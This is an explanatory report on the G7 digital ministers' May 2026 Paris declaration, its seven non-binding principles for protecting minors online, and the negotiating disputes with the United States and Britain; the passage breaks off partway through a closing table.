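# The G7 digital ministers' Paris declaration of May 2026 on AI safety and the protection of minors online

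## What did the ministers adopt in Paris, and what force does it have?

The digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted the G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital and Technology in Paris on 29 May 2026. In this four-page joint statement, they set four priorities: promoting secure artificial intelligence (AI), boosting AI adoption for economic growth, making the digital sector more resilient and less wasteful of resources, and fostering a safer digital space for minors. They also adopted two shorter texts, one setting out seven principles for protecting minors and the other defining degrees of openness in AI. None of the three texts is a treaty or creates legal obligations.

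### How the G7 works

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. The French Treasury (2026) describes it as a forum, created in 1975 on France's initiative, where members can air their disagreements frankly.

One G7 member holds the presidency each calendar year: Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. That country chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings and drafts the texts. It also hosts a summit of presidents and prime ministers, which France held at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. Ministers meet separately in "tracks" such as finance, trade and digital affairs, and their results feed into the summit.

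Comparison with the previous digital declaration suggests that the presidency influences the ministers' priorities. The declaration adopted in Montréal on 9 December 2025, under Canada's presidency, mostly covered AI adoption, quantum technologies and supply chains (G7, 2025). It had one sentence on the potential of open-source solutions for AI and growth, and nothing on the safety of minors online. Less than six months later, under France, protecting minors was one of four priorities and open AI had its own document. Quantum technologies and semiconductors received only a sentence welcoming the continued work of existing groups.

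The presidency cannot impose its draft, though. G7 ministers do not vote, and every government has to accept the joint text, so one firm refusal is enough to weaken or remove a passage. According to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, American reservations left the passage on data centres less ambitious than France had wanted. France also met American and British resistance over minors.

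An agreement of this sort is only a political commitment. States normally take on legal duties towards each other by signing and ratifying treaties. The ministers did neither here, and no body can hear a complaint that a member has ignored the text. Nancy Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, calls the commitments that leaders make at G7 summits "politically binding", which in practice means that a government that breaks them risks embarrassment. The ministers left themselves even more room in the companion texts, describing the openness document as a "non-binding reference" and accepting in the principles for minors that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to implementation.

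In the Declaration, the ministers "call on" companies to turn its principles into action, but a company that ignores the call faces a penalty only where a domestic or European law already provides for one. The EU's Digital Services Act is such a law, and France cites it as part of the basis for its work on minors. At the closing press conference, Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister who hosted the meeting, said that governments could now ask much more of digital platforms and would leave them "no choice but to change", according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The text does not support that claim, though the Declaration can help a government that wants stricter rules to argue that its partners have accepted the same aims.

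### Who took part, and how they reached a text

Most of what is public about the meeting's organisation comes from the G7 French Presidency's *Présidence française du G7* (2026), a press kit dated the day of the meeting. Le Hénanff, minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, led the digital track for France. The kit's list of planned attendees includes Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, Karsten Wildberger for Germany, Adolfo Urso for Italy and Evan Solomon for Canada. Japan planned to send three deputy ministers from different departments, and Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, was to represent the EU. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) confirms that every member took part. Its record of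 bilateral meetings shows that Kendall, Wildberger and Urso were in Paris, but it does not name Kratsios.

France also invited Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland. This extended existing practice, since Canada had invited South Korea to Montréal, though France called the countries' presence an important innovation. The agenda lists them at a working breakfast and then at a half-hour session after the ministers adopted the Declaration, which was issued in the name of the G7 ministers alone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does much of the G7's research on digital policy, also sent its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used list of open-source software licences, had worked on the openness document for three months. The Open Source Initiative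 (2026) reports that its director, Duane O'Brien, presented that work to the ministers.

Officials did most of the negotiating beforehand. After France presented its priorities on 3 February, they held four two-day working meetings:

- 24–25 February, held remotely
- 24–25 March, in Paris
- 22–23 April, in Paris
- 26–27 May, in Paris

Between these, they met online on 15 April, 12–13 May and 20 May. The last working meeting ended two days before the ministers met. The ministers' agenda gave 70 minutes to each priority and ten to adopting the Declaration, which left little time for redrafting.

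The published text contains two unmatched closing square brackets in a passage on energy systems. Negotiators use square brackets to mark wording they have not yet settled, so these are probably left over from a late draft.

### Which documents exist, and who endorsed them

Sources differ on how many texts came out of the meeting. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by Boursorama (2026), reported four annexes, one for each priority, but did not name them. Japan's ministry attaches only two texts besides the Declaration. The Declaration itself links to six papers on a French government website, with four under resilience, one under AI adoption, one under minors and none under secure AI.

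| Paper | Published in the name of | Ministers' wording in the Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Principles for minors | All the G7 ministers | "we support" |
| Openness document | All the G7 ministers | "Our Vision" |
| List of practices on resource efficiency | French presidency | "we note" |
| Overview of ways to measure AI's energy and resource use | French presidency | "we note" |
| Policy paper on agentic AI | Inria, a French research institute | "we note" |
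| Work on public procurement of AI | OECD, according to the Declaration | "we note" |

Only the first two, the G7 principles for minors and the G7 (2026) openness document, were endorsed by all the members. In the principles, the ministers write that they "support these principles". The openness document is also written in their name, and the French press kit confirms that the members approved it.

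The other four are background papers. France's list of practices, the G7 French Presidency's *Illustrative list of G7 governmental and private actors' existing practices* (2026), collects 32 examples, from EU repair and recycling rules to tools for measuring the power that AI chips draw. According to its introduction, they "carry no prescriptive dimension". The overview of measurement methods has a slightly stronger basis. According to the G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026), the G7 had asked for it in an energy and AI work plan adopted in November 2025. That non-binding plan led to work under the next presidency, though the ministers only noted the result.

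The difference between noting a paper and endorsing it matters most for Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy. Inria drew on workshops with more than 80 participants from all the G7 countries, but its own task force wrote the paper. The paper's most urgent recommendation is that governments "ensure sovereignty" by investing in domestic systems and diversifying suppliers, because a few providers dominate the market. It also recommends reviewing six articles of the EU's AI Act. Because the ministers noted the paper without endorsing it, neither recommendation is a G7 position.

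The members may also have agreed on an implementation plan. In February the French Economy Ministry's *Présidence française du G7* (2026) promised an action plan to turn the principles for minors into concrete cooperation. After the Paris meeting, UNICEF's *First-ever G7 principles to protect children online* urged members to publish "the agreed implementation plan". The Declaration does not mention such a plan, and Japan's ministry does not list one. Either the members agreed on a plan and did not publish it, or UNICEF was referring to something less formal.

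### How to read the verbs

Nothing in the Declaration is enforceable, so it matters how firmly the ministers worded each point. No official guide ranks their verbs by strength, but the ministers use them consistently enough to support a rough ranking.

"Support" is the strongest of the common verbs. When the ministers write "we support a Common G7 Set of Principles" for minors, they adopt the content as their own. "Commend" expresses approval of work that others may have done or will carry on. The ministers "commend the revised Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework", a questionnaire run by the OECD in which AI developers publicly describe how they manage risks. In Montréal, they had only recognised the framework's role. They did not undertake in either text to make any company complete the questionnaire.

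"Welcome" expresses goodwill towards something without taking a position on its details. The ministers welcome the initiatives of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group, a wider circle of supporting countries, and the American presidency in 2027. "Note" is weaker. When the ministers write "we note the French Presidency's efforts" on resource efficiency, they acknowledge only that the work exists. The verb is useful when the presidency wants a paper on the record and another member does not want to be associated with its contents.

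"Will initiate discussions" should be judged differently, because it is a promise about the future, and holding a meeting is enough to keep it. The ministers write that "we will initiate discussions" on comparing methods of AI risk assessment, which commits them all. Only "the French Presidency" promises to initiate discussions on a scientific initiative to study the digital services that minors use.

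Summaries can easily overstate the declaration's wording. On protecting minors, the ministers "note the importance" of action by companies and governments. Agence Europe reported this as a responsibility to take protective measures, which is considerably stronger. The British government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) describes the whole text as setting out "commitments", the first of them on "AI safety". However, the ministers' own heading is "Promoting Secure AI", and much of what follows it is acknowledgement and praise.

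### Do members keep promises of this kind?

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, provides some evidence on this. It has graded members' compliance every year since 1996. Its analysts pick a sample of the commitments leaders made at a summit and search public sources for what each member did afterwards. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for inaction or action against the commitment. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%.

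The conversion may lead a casual reader to think the results are better than they are. The G7 would score 50% if every member did half of what each commitment required, so a score of 80% does not mean that members fully kept four commitments in five.

For the 2025 summit at Kananaskis in Canada, the group's final report by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, covers 20 of 148 commitments and arrives at an average of +0.61, or 80%. Six of the 20 concerned digital matters:

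| Commitment from 2025 | Average | Members with only partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in quantum technology | 100% | None |
| Closing digital divides | 94% | Germany |
| AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Quantum-resilient data security | 88% | France, Japan |
| Training for jobs in the quantum sector | 88% | Italy, United States |
| AI for energy systems and supply chains | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

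No member received a −1 on any of them. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) gives an average of 91% for the summit's AI, quantum and digital commitments, with the United States at 84%.

The longer record is weaker, according to Scott in *G7 France*, the summit volume that includes the article mentioned above. Scott puts average compliance at 74% for the 22 digital and AI commitments that the group has assessed, out of 332 that leaders have made. The G7's average across all subjects is 78%. Britain has the highest digital and AI score at 90%, the United States, France and Germany each have 76%, and Italy has the lowest at 51%. The 74% is best treated as approximate, because Scott also gives 72% and 75% as the two lowest yearly scores and several years above 90%, which are hard to reconcile with such a low average.

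It is doubtful how much of this applies to the Paris Declaration, because the group grades leaders' commitments and the Declaration comes from ministers. The group also measures whether a member acted after the summit, not whether it acted because of the summit, so a government that already planned to fund quantum research gets full marks on a promise to promote it. The lowest score in the 2025 sample, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap with defined criteria for critical minerals markets, one of the few commitments that called for a specific joint product.

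The Paris text contains little that the group could grade. Welcoming or noting something requires no further action from the ministers. The forward-looking sentences mostly commit members to continue existing programmes, to "strive" to identify solutions on energy, or to discuss risk assessment and ways to detect AI-generated content. Members could score very well on these commitments without changing much.

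## What do the seven principles for minors ask of companies and governments?

The principles for minors are more specific than the Declaration. The G7 ministers address most of the requests in them to "digital services providers", a term they do not define but that clearly includes social networks and video platforms. They ask less of governments, mainly education, awareness campaigns, help for victims and cooperation with one another. Almost every request comes with a qualifier.

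The ministers also define "minors" loosely, saying only that the word includes children and adolescents. The call on child safety that the G7 leaders issued at Évian in June is more exact, covering everyone under 18.

### The principles in order

Principle 1 concerns age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The ministers want it used to keep minors away from things the law already forbids them, such as pornography, alcohol and tobacco, and to give them age-appropriate versions of other services. They do not say whether the service, an app store or a specialist firm should check ages.

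Under the principles, age checks should be "robust" and "reliable", which favours strong proof of age, but they should also use the "least invasive means" that are fair and technically feasible, which favours asking for as little information as possible. They should allow for parental consent "when needed". They should also be "consistent with applicable laws", so a government without an age-check law does not have to pass one. According to the French government's press kit for the meeting, *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), one aim of the principles was to rule out self-declaration, in which users type in a date of birth, but the adopted text does not rule it out.

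Principle 2 covers safety by design, which means building protections into a service from the start. The ministers ask for default settings that protect minors' privacy and safety, and for tools that let families limit screen time. They also want services to protect minors from being located or contacted without consent, and from features that lead to compulsive use. They don't make these requests subject to applicable law or technical feasibility, so this is the least hedged of the seven principles. But it is vague, because the ministers give examples without minimum standards and ask governments only to work with companies, civil society and researchers to inform further discussion of the settings.

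The ministers use their strongest verb in Principle 3, where they write that the creation and distribution of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) "must be prevented". The same applies to criminal activity related to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without that person's consent. Both include material made with AI. The ministers do not name who must do the preventing, and they add that it should be consistent with members' "current applicable legal obligations", so members do not have to change their laws. That makes little difference for CSAM, which is already illegal in every G7 country. It matters more for NCII, because the ministers cover only the related "criminal activity" and each country decides what is criminal.

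For companies, Principle 3 mostly refers to older voluntary texts. A 2021 G7 action plan encourages companies to endorse, at a minimum, a 2020 set of voluntary principles on child sexual exploitation. The ministers also want victims to have access to support and police to have the means to investigate, but they set aside no money for either.

Under Principle 4, parents and carers should have effective, easy-to-use tools for managing a child's account, privacy settings, screen time and exposure to content. The tools should be interoperable "when technically feasible", so that, for instance, a time limit set once on a phone would apply in every app. Companies know far more than governments about what their own systems can do, so they have a large say in what counts as feasible. Companies and governments share responsibility for campaigns that teach families how to use the tools.

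Under Principle 5, minors should receive a "comprehensive education" in how digital systems work and how to judge what they see online, but the ministers do not say who should provide it. Digital ministers have little power to commit anyone to this, since they do not run schools, and in Canada, Germany and the United States most decisions about schooling belong to provinces or states. The ministers are more specific about companies, which should explain how they use personal data to shape what a user sees and offer clear ways to change it. Companies should also write terms and conditions that minors can understand and put reporting tools where people can find them. Minors should be able to recognise AI-made content "through technical means", which could be anything from a visible label to a hidden watermark.

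Under Principle 6, services should assess the risks to minors and reduce them. The ministers' examples are rapid alerts about crimes, links to sources of help and child-friendly reporting tools. These duties are again limited to "current applicable legal obligations". Providers should also "promote meaningful transparency" about their safeguards, though the ministers do not ask them to publish their risk assessments, repeat them at set intervals or let an outsider check them. One sentence in the English text of this principle is garbled, and its subject is unclear. Judging by the official French translation (G7, 2026), it seems to mean that providers must support an evidence-based approach to minors' safety.

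Principle 7 is about cooperation between companies and everyone with relevant knowledge, including researchers, parents, teachers, doctors and, "when applicable", public authorities. The ministers also write there that data sharing "can improve understanding of the relevant risks", which is an argument for giving researchers access to data but does not give them a right to it. *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, a UK government press release from the day of the meeting, uses stronger wording in stating that countries "agreed that data sharing between online platforms, parents and researchers should be improved".

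### The clause on recommendation systems

The ministers make their most specific demand in Principle 2, on recommendation systems, the software that chooses what each user sees next. These systems should rank suitable content higher, limit risks to minors, and give parents and minors settings to control their experience and data. The ministers also write that the systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online".

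This concerns the core of how a video app chooses what to show. The app typically narrows millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates for each user. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, such as how long they would watch and whether they would like or share it. The app combines these predictions into a score and plays the highest-scoring video first. Engineers test changes on a sample of users and, where the goal is time spent, keep the changes that increase it.

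Suppose the score is the expected number of minutes watched, and a prank video unsuitable for young teenagers gets 3.0 while a science clip gets 2.5, so the prank video ranks first. If the company adds a bonus of 1 for suitable content, the science clip overtakes it with 3.5. A bonus of only 0.1 would leave the order unchanged, yet the company could truthfully claim that its system no longer maximises engagement alone. The ministers set no target or test that would separate a real change from a token one. A regulator could not enforce the clause as it stands, but could use the idea as a starting point for a rule.

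The French translation differs from the English in a way that could matter if a government copied the wording into law. In the English version, systems should not maximise attention and engagement, while in the French they should not be *conçus* (designed) to capture attention and maximise engagement. An investigator applying the French wording would look for evidence of the company's aims, such as internal targets. The English wording would also let them judge a system by its effect on minors' viewing habits.

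At their summit less than three weeks later, the G7 leaders kept only part of the clause. They repeated the request that recommendation systems favour age-appropriate content and reduce risks, and they mentioned concerns about features that maximise engagement, but they left out the sentence against maximising it. They did not reject the clause, since they welcomed the ministers' principles as a whole, but a government that wants to cite the full clause would have to use the ministers' text.

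Platforms in the EU already face legal pressure on this point. The European Commission (2026) preliminarily found in February that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It has also opened proceedings against the providers of Instagram and Facebook over the effects of algorithms and addictive design on minors. The TikTok finding, which came three months before the Paris meeting, is not final, but the Act carries penalties.

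### A video app with 14-year-old users

The table uses the example of a company that runs a short-video app in all seven countries and wants to follow the principles for its 14-year-old users. It lists what the company would have to provide and what it could still decide for itself where national law sets no rule.

| Part of the app | What the principles call for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
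| Age check | A reliable way of telling that the user is a minor | The method, and whether the company needs an exact age |
| Default settings | Privacy and safety protections from the moment the account opens; no location tracking or contact without consent | Whether strangers can see the account; whether the teenager or a parent gives consent |
| Video feed | Ranking that favours suitable content and does not maximise engagement; settings to adjust it | How much weight engagement may keep; whether a feed without personal recommendations must be available |
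| Screen time | Tools for limiting it; protection from habit-forming features | The number of minutes; whether autoplay and endless scrolling count as habit-forming |
| Parental controls | Simple tools covering privacy, time, content and the account | Whether parents can read messages; whether a 14-year-old can refuse supervision |
| Reporting | Easy-to-find ways to report harm and illegal content; links to help; rapid alerts about crimes | How quickly the company must answer, and who checks that it does |
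| Risk assessment | Regular attention to risks and openness about safeguards | How often to assess, what to publish and whether to hire an auditor |
| Data access | An explanation to users of how their data shape the feed; sharing of data with researchers and others | Which data, which researchers and on what terms |

The hardest choices concern teenagers and their parents. The ministers want parents to manage a child's privacy settings and exposure to content. They also want minors to make "informed independent decisions" and list autonomy among the things that services should support. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict when a 14-year-old looks for information about sexuality or about violence at home and does not want a parent to know. The company would have to settle that conflict itself, probably differently for a 14-year-old than for an 8-year-old, and the ministers do not specify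 any ages.

The principles also don't specify whether the 14-year-old should be allowed on the app. UNICEF's *Drawing a line in digital spaces* (2026) lists 36 jurisdictions that were discussing, proposing or adopting age limits for social media as of 13 March. Of the 29 that had specified an age, 24 had chosen under 15 or under 16. France's proposed minimum age was 15 and Britain's was 16, while the figures for Canada and the United States were 14 and 13. Under those limits, the app would have to refuse the 14-year-old an account in Paris and London but could allow one in Toronto and New York, and it could follow the principles in all four cities.

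### Would platforms have "no choice but to change"?

The ministers allow for that sort of variation in their closing paragraphs, where they leave implementation to each jurisdiction and only "call on" providers to turn the principles into action. They affirm that policymaking should include listening to minors and parents, and commit to closer cooperation on measures and research priorities. They set no deadline, and no company or government has to report on what it has done.

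The Canadian news channel CP24 reported Le Hénanff as saying that platforms would have no choice but to change. Judging by these paragraphs, that statement describes what France wants to happen next. Jiji Press' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* gives a more cautious version of the same press conference, in which Le Hénanff presented the principles as a basis for stricter requirements on platforms. This claim is easier to defend, because an official who proposes limits on engagement-driven feeds can now cite American and British support for the general idea. The official still has to get the limits into law and enforce them, and companies can still choose whether to change in countries where nobody does so.

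### What the evidence on social media and mental health shows

The ministers describe the harm these principles are meant to prevent cautiously. They write that "concerns have been raised", including by scientists, about excessive screen time and services that try to maximise attention. They then say more firmly that these "can lead to" compulsive use and may affect self-esteem. According to the French government, 99% of French 11- to 17-year-olds use at least one online platform, and 67% of 8- to 10-year-olds report having a social media account, although most networks set a minimum age of 13. These figures measure exposure, and assessing harm requires other kinds of study.

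Large studies generally find that adolescents who use social media more have slightly worse mental health. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Use and Internalizing Symptoms in Clinical and Community Adolescent Samples*, pooled 143 studies with about 1.1 million participants. In the clinical samples, symptoms such as anxiety and depression had a correlation of 0.08 with time spent on social media and 0.12 with engagement with it. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in common, roughly 0.6% and 1.4%. The pattern in the general population was similar.

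It is harder to establish whether social media causes the difference, since unhappy teenagers may also use their phones more. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later, with standardised effects of 0.07 and 0.09, while a rise in symptoms did not predict heavier use. This supports the view that social media contributes to the problem, though something else could still explain both changes. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (US National Academies, 2024) reviewed the wider literature and found that it did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the whole population. A minority of teenagers could still be seriously harmed even if the average effect is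 small.

Advocates have made stronger claims than the ministers. An essay on child safety in the summit volume, *G7 France*, refers to a "substantial and convergent body of research" linking heavy use to anxiety, depression, disordered eating and poor sleep, especially among girls. There is good evidence of a link, but its size and cause are much less settled than that phrase implies. The ministers' wording, "concerns have been raised", reflects the research more accurately.

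The studies above measure how much adolescents use social media, but they do not test what happens when an app stops ranking videos by expected engagement, the change the ministers ask for in Principle 2. Australia, the only country with an age limit in operation when UNICEF made its count in March, has begun a full evaluation. Useful results on well-being will take years and will concern a ban, not a redesigned feed. The companies are in the best position to measure the effects of a redesign, because they constantly run experiments on their feeds and hold the viewing records.

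### The planned scientific initiative

The Declaration (G7, 2026) addresses the research problem in only one sentence, in which France promises to start discussions on a scientific initiative. The press kit suggests that members saw the need for it during the negotiations, when they found that they all lacked long-term data on how risks change with technology and habits.

The idea had become more definite by 20 October, when the ministers met by video. According to Teleborsa's *G7, proposta una piattaforma internazionale per tutelare i minori dai rischi digitali* (2026), Le Hénanff proposed an international scientific platform on the risks of digital technologies and screen use for minors. France wants to develop it with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the WHO's network of research centres. The platform would have four tasks:

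- building an international database on how digital media and screen use affect minors
- identifying gaps in scientific knowledge
- mapping current research so that teams can work together
- developing shared resources that make studies easier to compare

The last task may be the most useful, because researchers who measure "social media use" differently will find different effects and argue about what they mean. However, a database of existing studies would not by itself give anyone access to the platforms' records. The leaders went somewhat further in June, when they backed data sharing, impartial evaluation and common standards for assessing how algorithms affect minors' safety.

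France has not yet secured agreement on the proposed platform. Urso, the Italian minister, supported the aims but asked how the platform would be funded and governed and how it would develop. The G7 still has to examine the proposal further, and France hands over the presidency at the end of December.

### How children's organisations and critics reacted

UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, had supplied the ministers with evidence beforehand. It welcomed the agreement as a landmark and said it was the first time the world's largest economies had agreed on a shared approach to child safety online. Its deputy executive director, Kitty van der Heijden, said the important thing now was to turn the principles into "concrete obligations" for companies quickly. UNICEF also read the clause on recommender systems as a commitment to put children's safety and well-being ahead of engagement,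 although the ministers did not set that order of priority.

UNICEF was more guarded about age assurance, though it did not openly object. Its statement has an asterisk after "appropriate", with a note repeating the ministers' list of adjectives, from "robust" to "interoperable". Its doubts are plainer in the March paper, where it called age assurance a "critical and unresolved" challenge and found that most governments considering age limits had not worked out how to enforce them. It also warned that an age limit alone leaves harmful design in place for children who get around it, borrow an account or use an app that the rules do not cover. UNICEF's *Age restrictions alone won't keep children safe online* (2025) had already cautioned that bans carry risks. These warnings are about bans, which the ministers did not propose, and they support the approach in Principle 2 over reliance on age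 checks.

e-Enfance, the French association behind the 3018 helpline for young people facing online abuse, supported the principles as well. It had taken part in discussions alongside the ministers' work and attended a meeting that Le Hénanff organised on the eve of the adoption, so its approval is not that of an outsider. The association endorsed age verification on condition that it is proportionate and protects privacy. It saw in the principles a confirmation of what it had argued for more than twenty years, and promised to keep working to have them translated into "effective obligations and operational tools". On this it and UNICEF agree: both like the content and want somebody to make it compulsory.

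The sharpest criticism came from Eve Harrison-Taylor, an international relations student at the University of Sheffield. *Can the G7 join together to protect young people online?* (2026) is mainly about the Évian summit. In it, Harrison-Taylor argues that war and security pushed child safety aside, leaving no formal framework or oversight to put pressure on states and companies. The essay understates what the leaders produced, since they issued a separate call on child safety, but it is right about the lack of oversight, and the ministers' text has the same problem. Harrison-Taylor proposes a dedicated G7 working group with published action plans. The leaders made a more modest request, that the ministers meet regularly and assess progress by the end of 2026.

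## Why did the United States and Britain resist France's child-safety commitments?

Neither government has publicly explained why it resisted parts of the text on minors. A White House official described the general American view that technology companies should adopt protections themselves and give parents more control. Britain gave no reasons, so any explanation of its position must be inferred from British law and what the government was doing at home that week.

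### What POLITICO reported

POLITICO made the dispute public on 27 May 2026, two days before the ministers met. A Romanian summary, DCNews' *SUA și Marea Britanie intră în conflict cu Franța*, attributes the story to four anonymous people involved in the talks. One, a French official, said that the United States and Britain were trying to "water down" the commitments on protecting minors. The other three, from industry, confirmed that members disagreed about child protection, but one of them thought the main problem was French "rigidity".

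None of the four sources was an American or British negotiator, so the claim that both countries wanted a weaker text comes from a single official on the other side of the argument. The industry sources support the claim that there was a dispute, but they had their own interest in it because companies would have to carry out most of what the ministers asked for.

The talks also seem to have overrun. Gândul's *SUA și Marea Britanie, în dezacord cu Franța privind protecția copiilor online* reports that negotiators missed a deadline and resumed the following week, on 26 and 27 May. The G7 French Presidency's press kit lists those two days as the fourth working meeting and does not mention an extension. However, the kit dates from 29 May, so France could have added the meeting to the calendar afterwards.

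A spokesperson for the French digital ministry denied any tension and said discussions would continue until the last moment. The spokesperson added that France held the presidency until December and could make more progress later if it did not get far enough that week. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology declined to comment.

Other journalists heard a calmer account that same Wednesday. *Online child protection likely to find favour at digital G7* (2026), an AFP story in The Star, reported that France was optimistic about a consensus on child protection and that Le Hénanff expected the environment to be the hardest subject. Coverage after the meeting fits this account. The headline of Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) calls the outcome an "accord a minima", a bare-minimum agreement, but the article names energy as the main sticking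 point with the United States. Agence Europe also linked American reservations to data centres and mentioned none about minors.

The two versions are compatible if members agreed fairly early to have a text on minors and then argued until late about how firm to make it. French officials also had a reason to complain to the press during the talks, since publicity put pressure on the other side. Both points are guesses, but they explain the evidence better than assuming that one set of reporters was wrong.

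### What the White House wanted

A White House official told POLITICO that the Trump administration believes platforms must take steps to protect children and should offer parents tools to control what their children do online. France would agree with both points, but the two governments differ over who decides how much protection is enough. If the state sets a minimum, it can fine a company that lets strangers message a 12-year-old by default, but if companies choose their own protections, the worst that company faces is criticism and perhaps the loss of some customers.

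French officials told reporters on 27 May that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech*). This is a French account of the American position on the whole tech agreement, so it doesn't prove that Washington objected to any particular sentence about minors. But it matches the "innovation-first approach" that POLITICO Pro's *The G-7 Tech Summit* (2026) attributes to the United States.

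American commercial interests were also at stake, because most of the largest platforms are American and bear much of the cost of stricter European rules. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to investigate whether British and EU policies push American companies to restrict speech. A non-binding G7 text would not add to those rules, but Le Hénanff planned to use it to demand more of the platforms. If Washington expected France to cite the text against American companies, it had good reason to keep the wording soft. No official has given this as the motive, but it seems the most likely one.

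American policy on child safety is less uniform than the French complaint implies. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. According to CEPA's *A glimmer of transatlantic tech consensus*, the message of a workshop held by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was that strict new laws are required. An essay in the summit volume to which Scott contributed notes that Congress, meanwhile, was still debating the Kids Online Safety Act.

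The preference for voluntary action predates Trump's return to office. In October 2024, the Biden administration and the British government issued a joint statement on children's online safety. The text published by the US Department of Commerce says that platforms need to tackle the most harmful illegal content proactively, but that companies "can elect to voluntarily extend" protections to children in other countries.

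### How far does American free-speech law explain it?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how governments can restrict speech, including speech that reaches children. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test, the law must serve an important interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

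The most relevant ruling is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, from June 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law required commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, that checking age is an ordinary way to do so, and that adults have no right to see it without proving their age. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny.

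The ruling covers pornography, where age checks are easier to defend. Social networks mostly carry speech that teenagers have a right to see, which the Supreme Court has protected much more strongly. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that states have no general power to shield children from ideas. A blanket age check on social media would therefore be far easier to challenge than the Texan one. The first G7 principle mentions both kinds of service, those that are illegal for minors and those that merely "pose risks" to them.

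The clause on recommendation systems raises a separate free-speech problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and ranks posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of a Californian law that restricts such feeds for minors unless a parent consents. An American official could therefore accept the ministers' sentence against maximising engagement, because the courts had not clearly ruled out such restrictions.

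These cases all concern laws, and the G7 was not writing one. The First Amendment does not prevent the United States from signing a voluntary request that companies behave better. It is a plausible reason for American negotiators to want references to free expression and existing law, but it cannot explain a refusal to discuss regulation at all, which was a political choice.

### Why would Britain object?

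Britain's resistance is harder to explain than that of the United States, because Britain had gone further than most G7 members in regulating platforms. Its Online Safety Act has required them to protect children since July 2025. Global Relay reports that in February the government proposed tightening the rules with a law requiring companies to take down abusive images. Given this record, the government had no obvious reason to oppose child protection itself.

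The most convincing explanation for Britain's resistance is timing. A British consultation on children's online safety closed only days before the Paris meeting. It covered possible bans or curfews for under-16s, limits on features such as infinite scrolling, and stronger parental controls, and the government had not yet responded. English courts expect a public body to consult while its plans are still at a formative stage. If ministers had signed a firm commitment on the same features that week, opponents could have argued that the government had made up its mind before reading the replies. Digital Journal's *Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (2026) reports that by mid-June Britain was moving to ban under-16s from social media, which suggests that in May it was keeping its options open rather than opposing strict rules.

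Britain may also have objected to the drafting. The Online Safety Act matches duties to the risks of each service, and the regulator, Ofcom, sets out the details in codes of practice. Wording modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act could have fitted that system badly or given companies a rival standard to cite against Ofcom. The British government may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the United States over a non-binding document, especially since Trump's order of February 2025 covered British rules too. No published source confirms any of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

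Britain's main objection was probably not to excluding self-declaration of age. Under the Online Safety Act, a user's own statement of age does not count as age verification or age estimation. Britain might still have resisted a blanket exclusion, since its law requires strong checks only for certain kinds of harmful content.

### French aims and the adopted text

In April, according to POLITICO, France said it wanted to use its presidency to create a "common framework of protection" for children online. Swissinfo's *La protección de menores y trabajar en unas reglas comunes* reports that, on the eve of the meeting, Le Hénanff linked the subject to France's own plan to ban under-15s from social media. FW.MEDIA's *Mineurs et réseaux sociaux* (2026) has since reported that plan's "censure", the French term for a legal annulment. France did not list a common age limit among its aims for the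 G7 text, so the lack of one in the principles is not evidence that France made a concession.

The press kit gives the clearest public list of what France was after.

| French aim | Adopted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the risks, including addictive features and effects on health | Names them, mostly as things that "can" or "may" happen | Met, in cautious terms |
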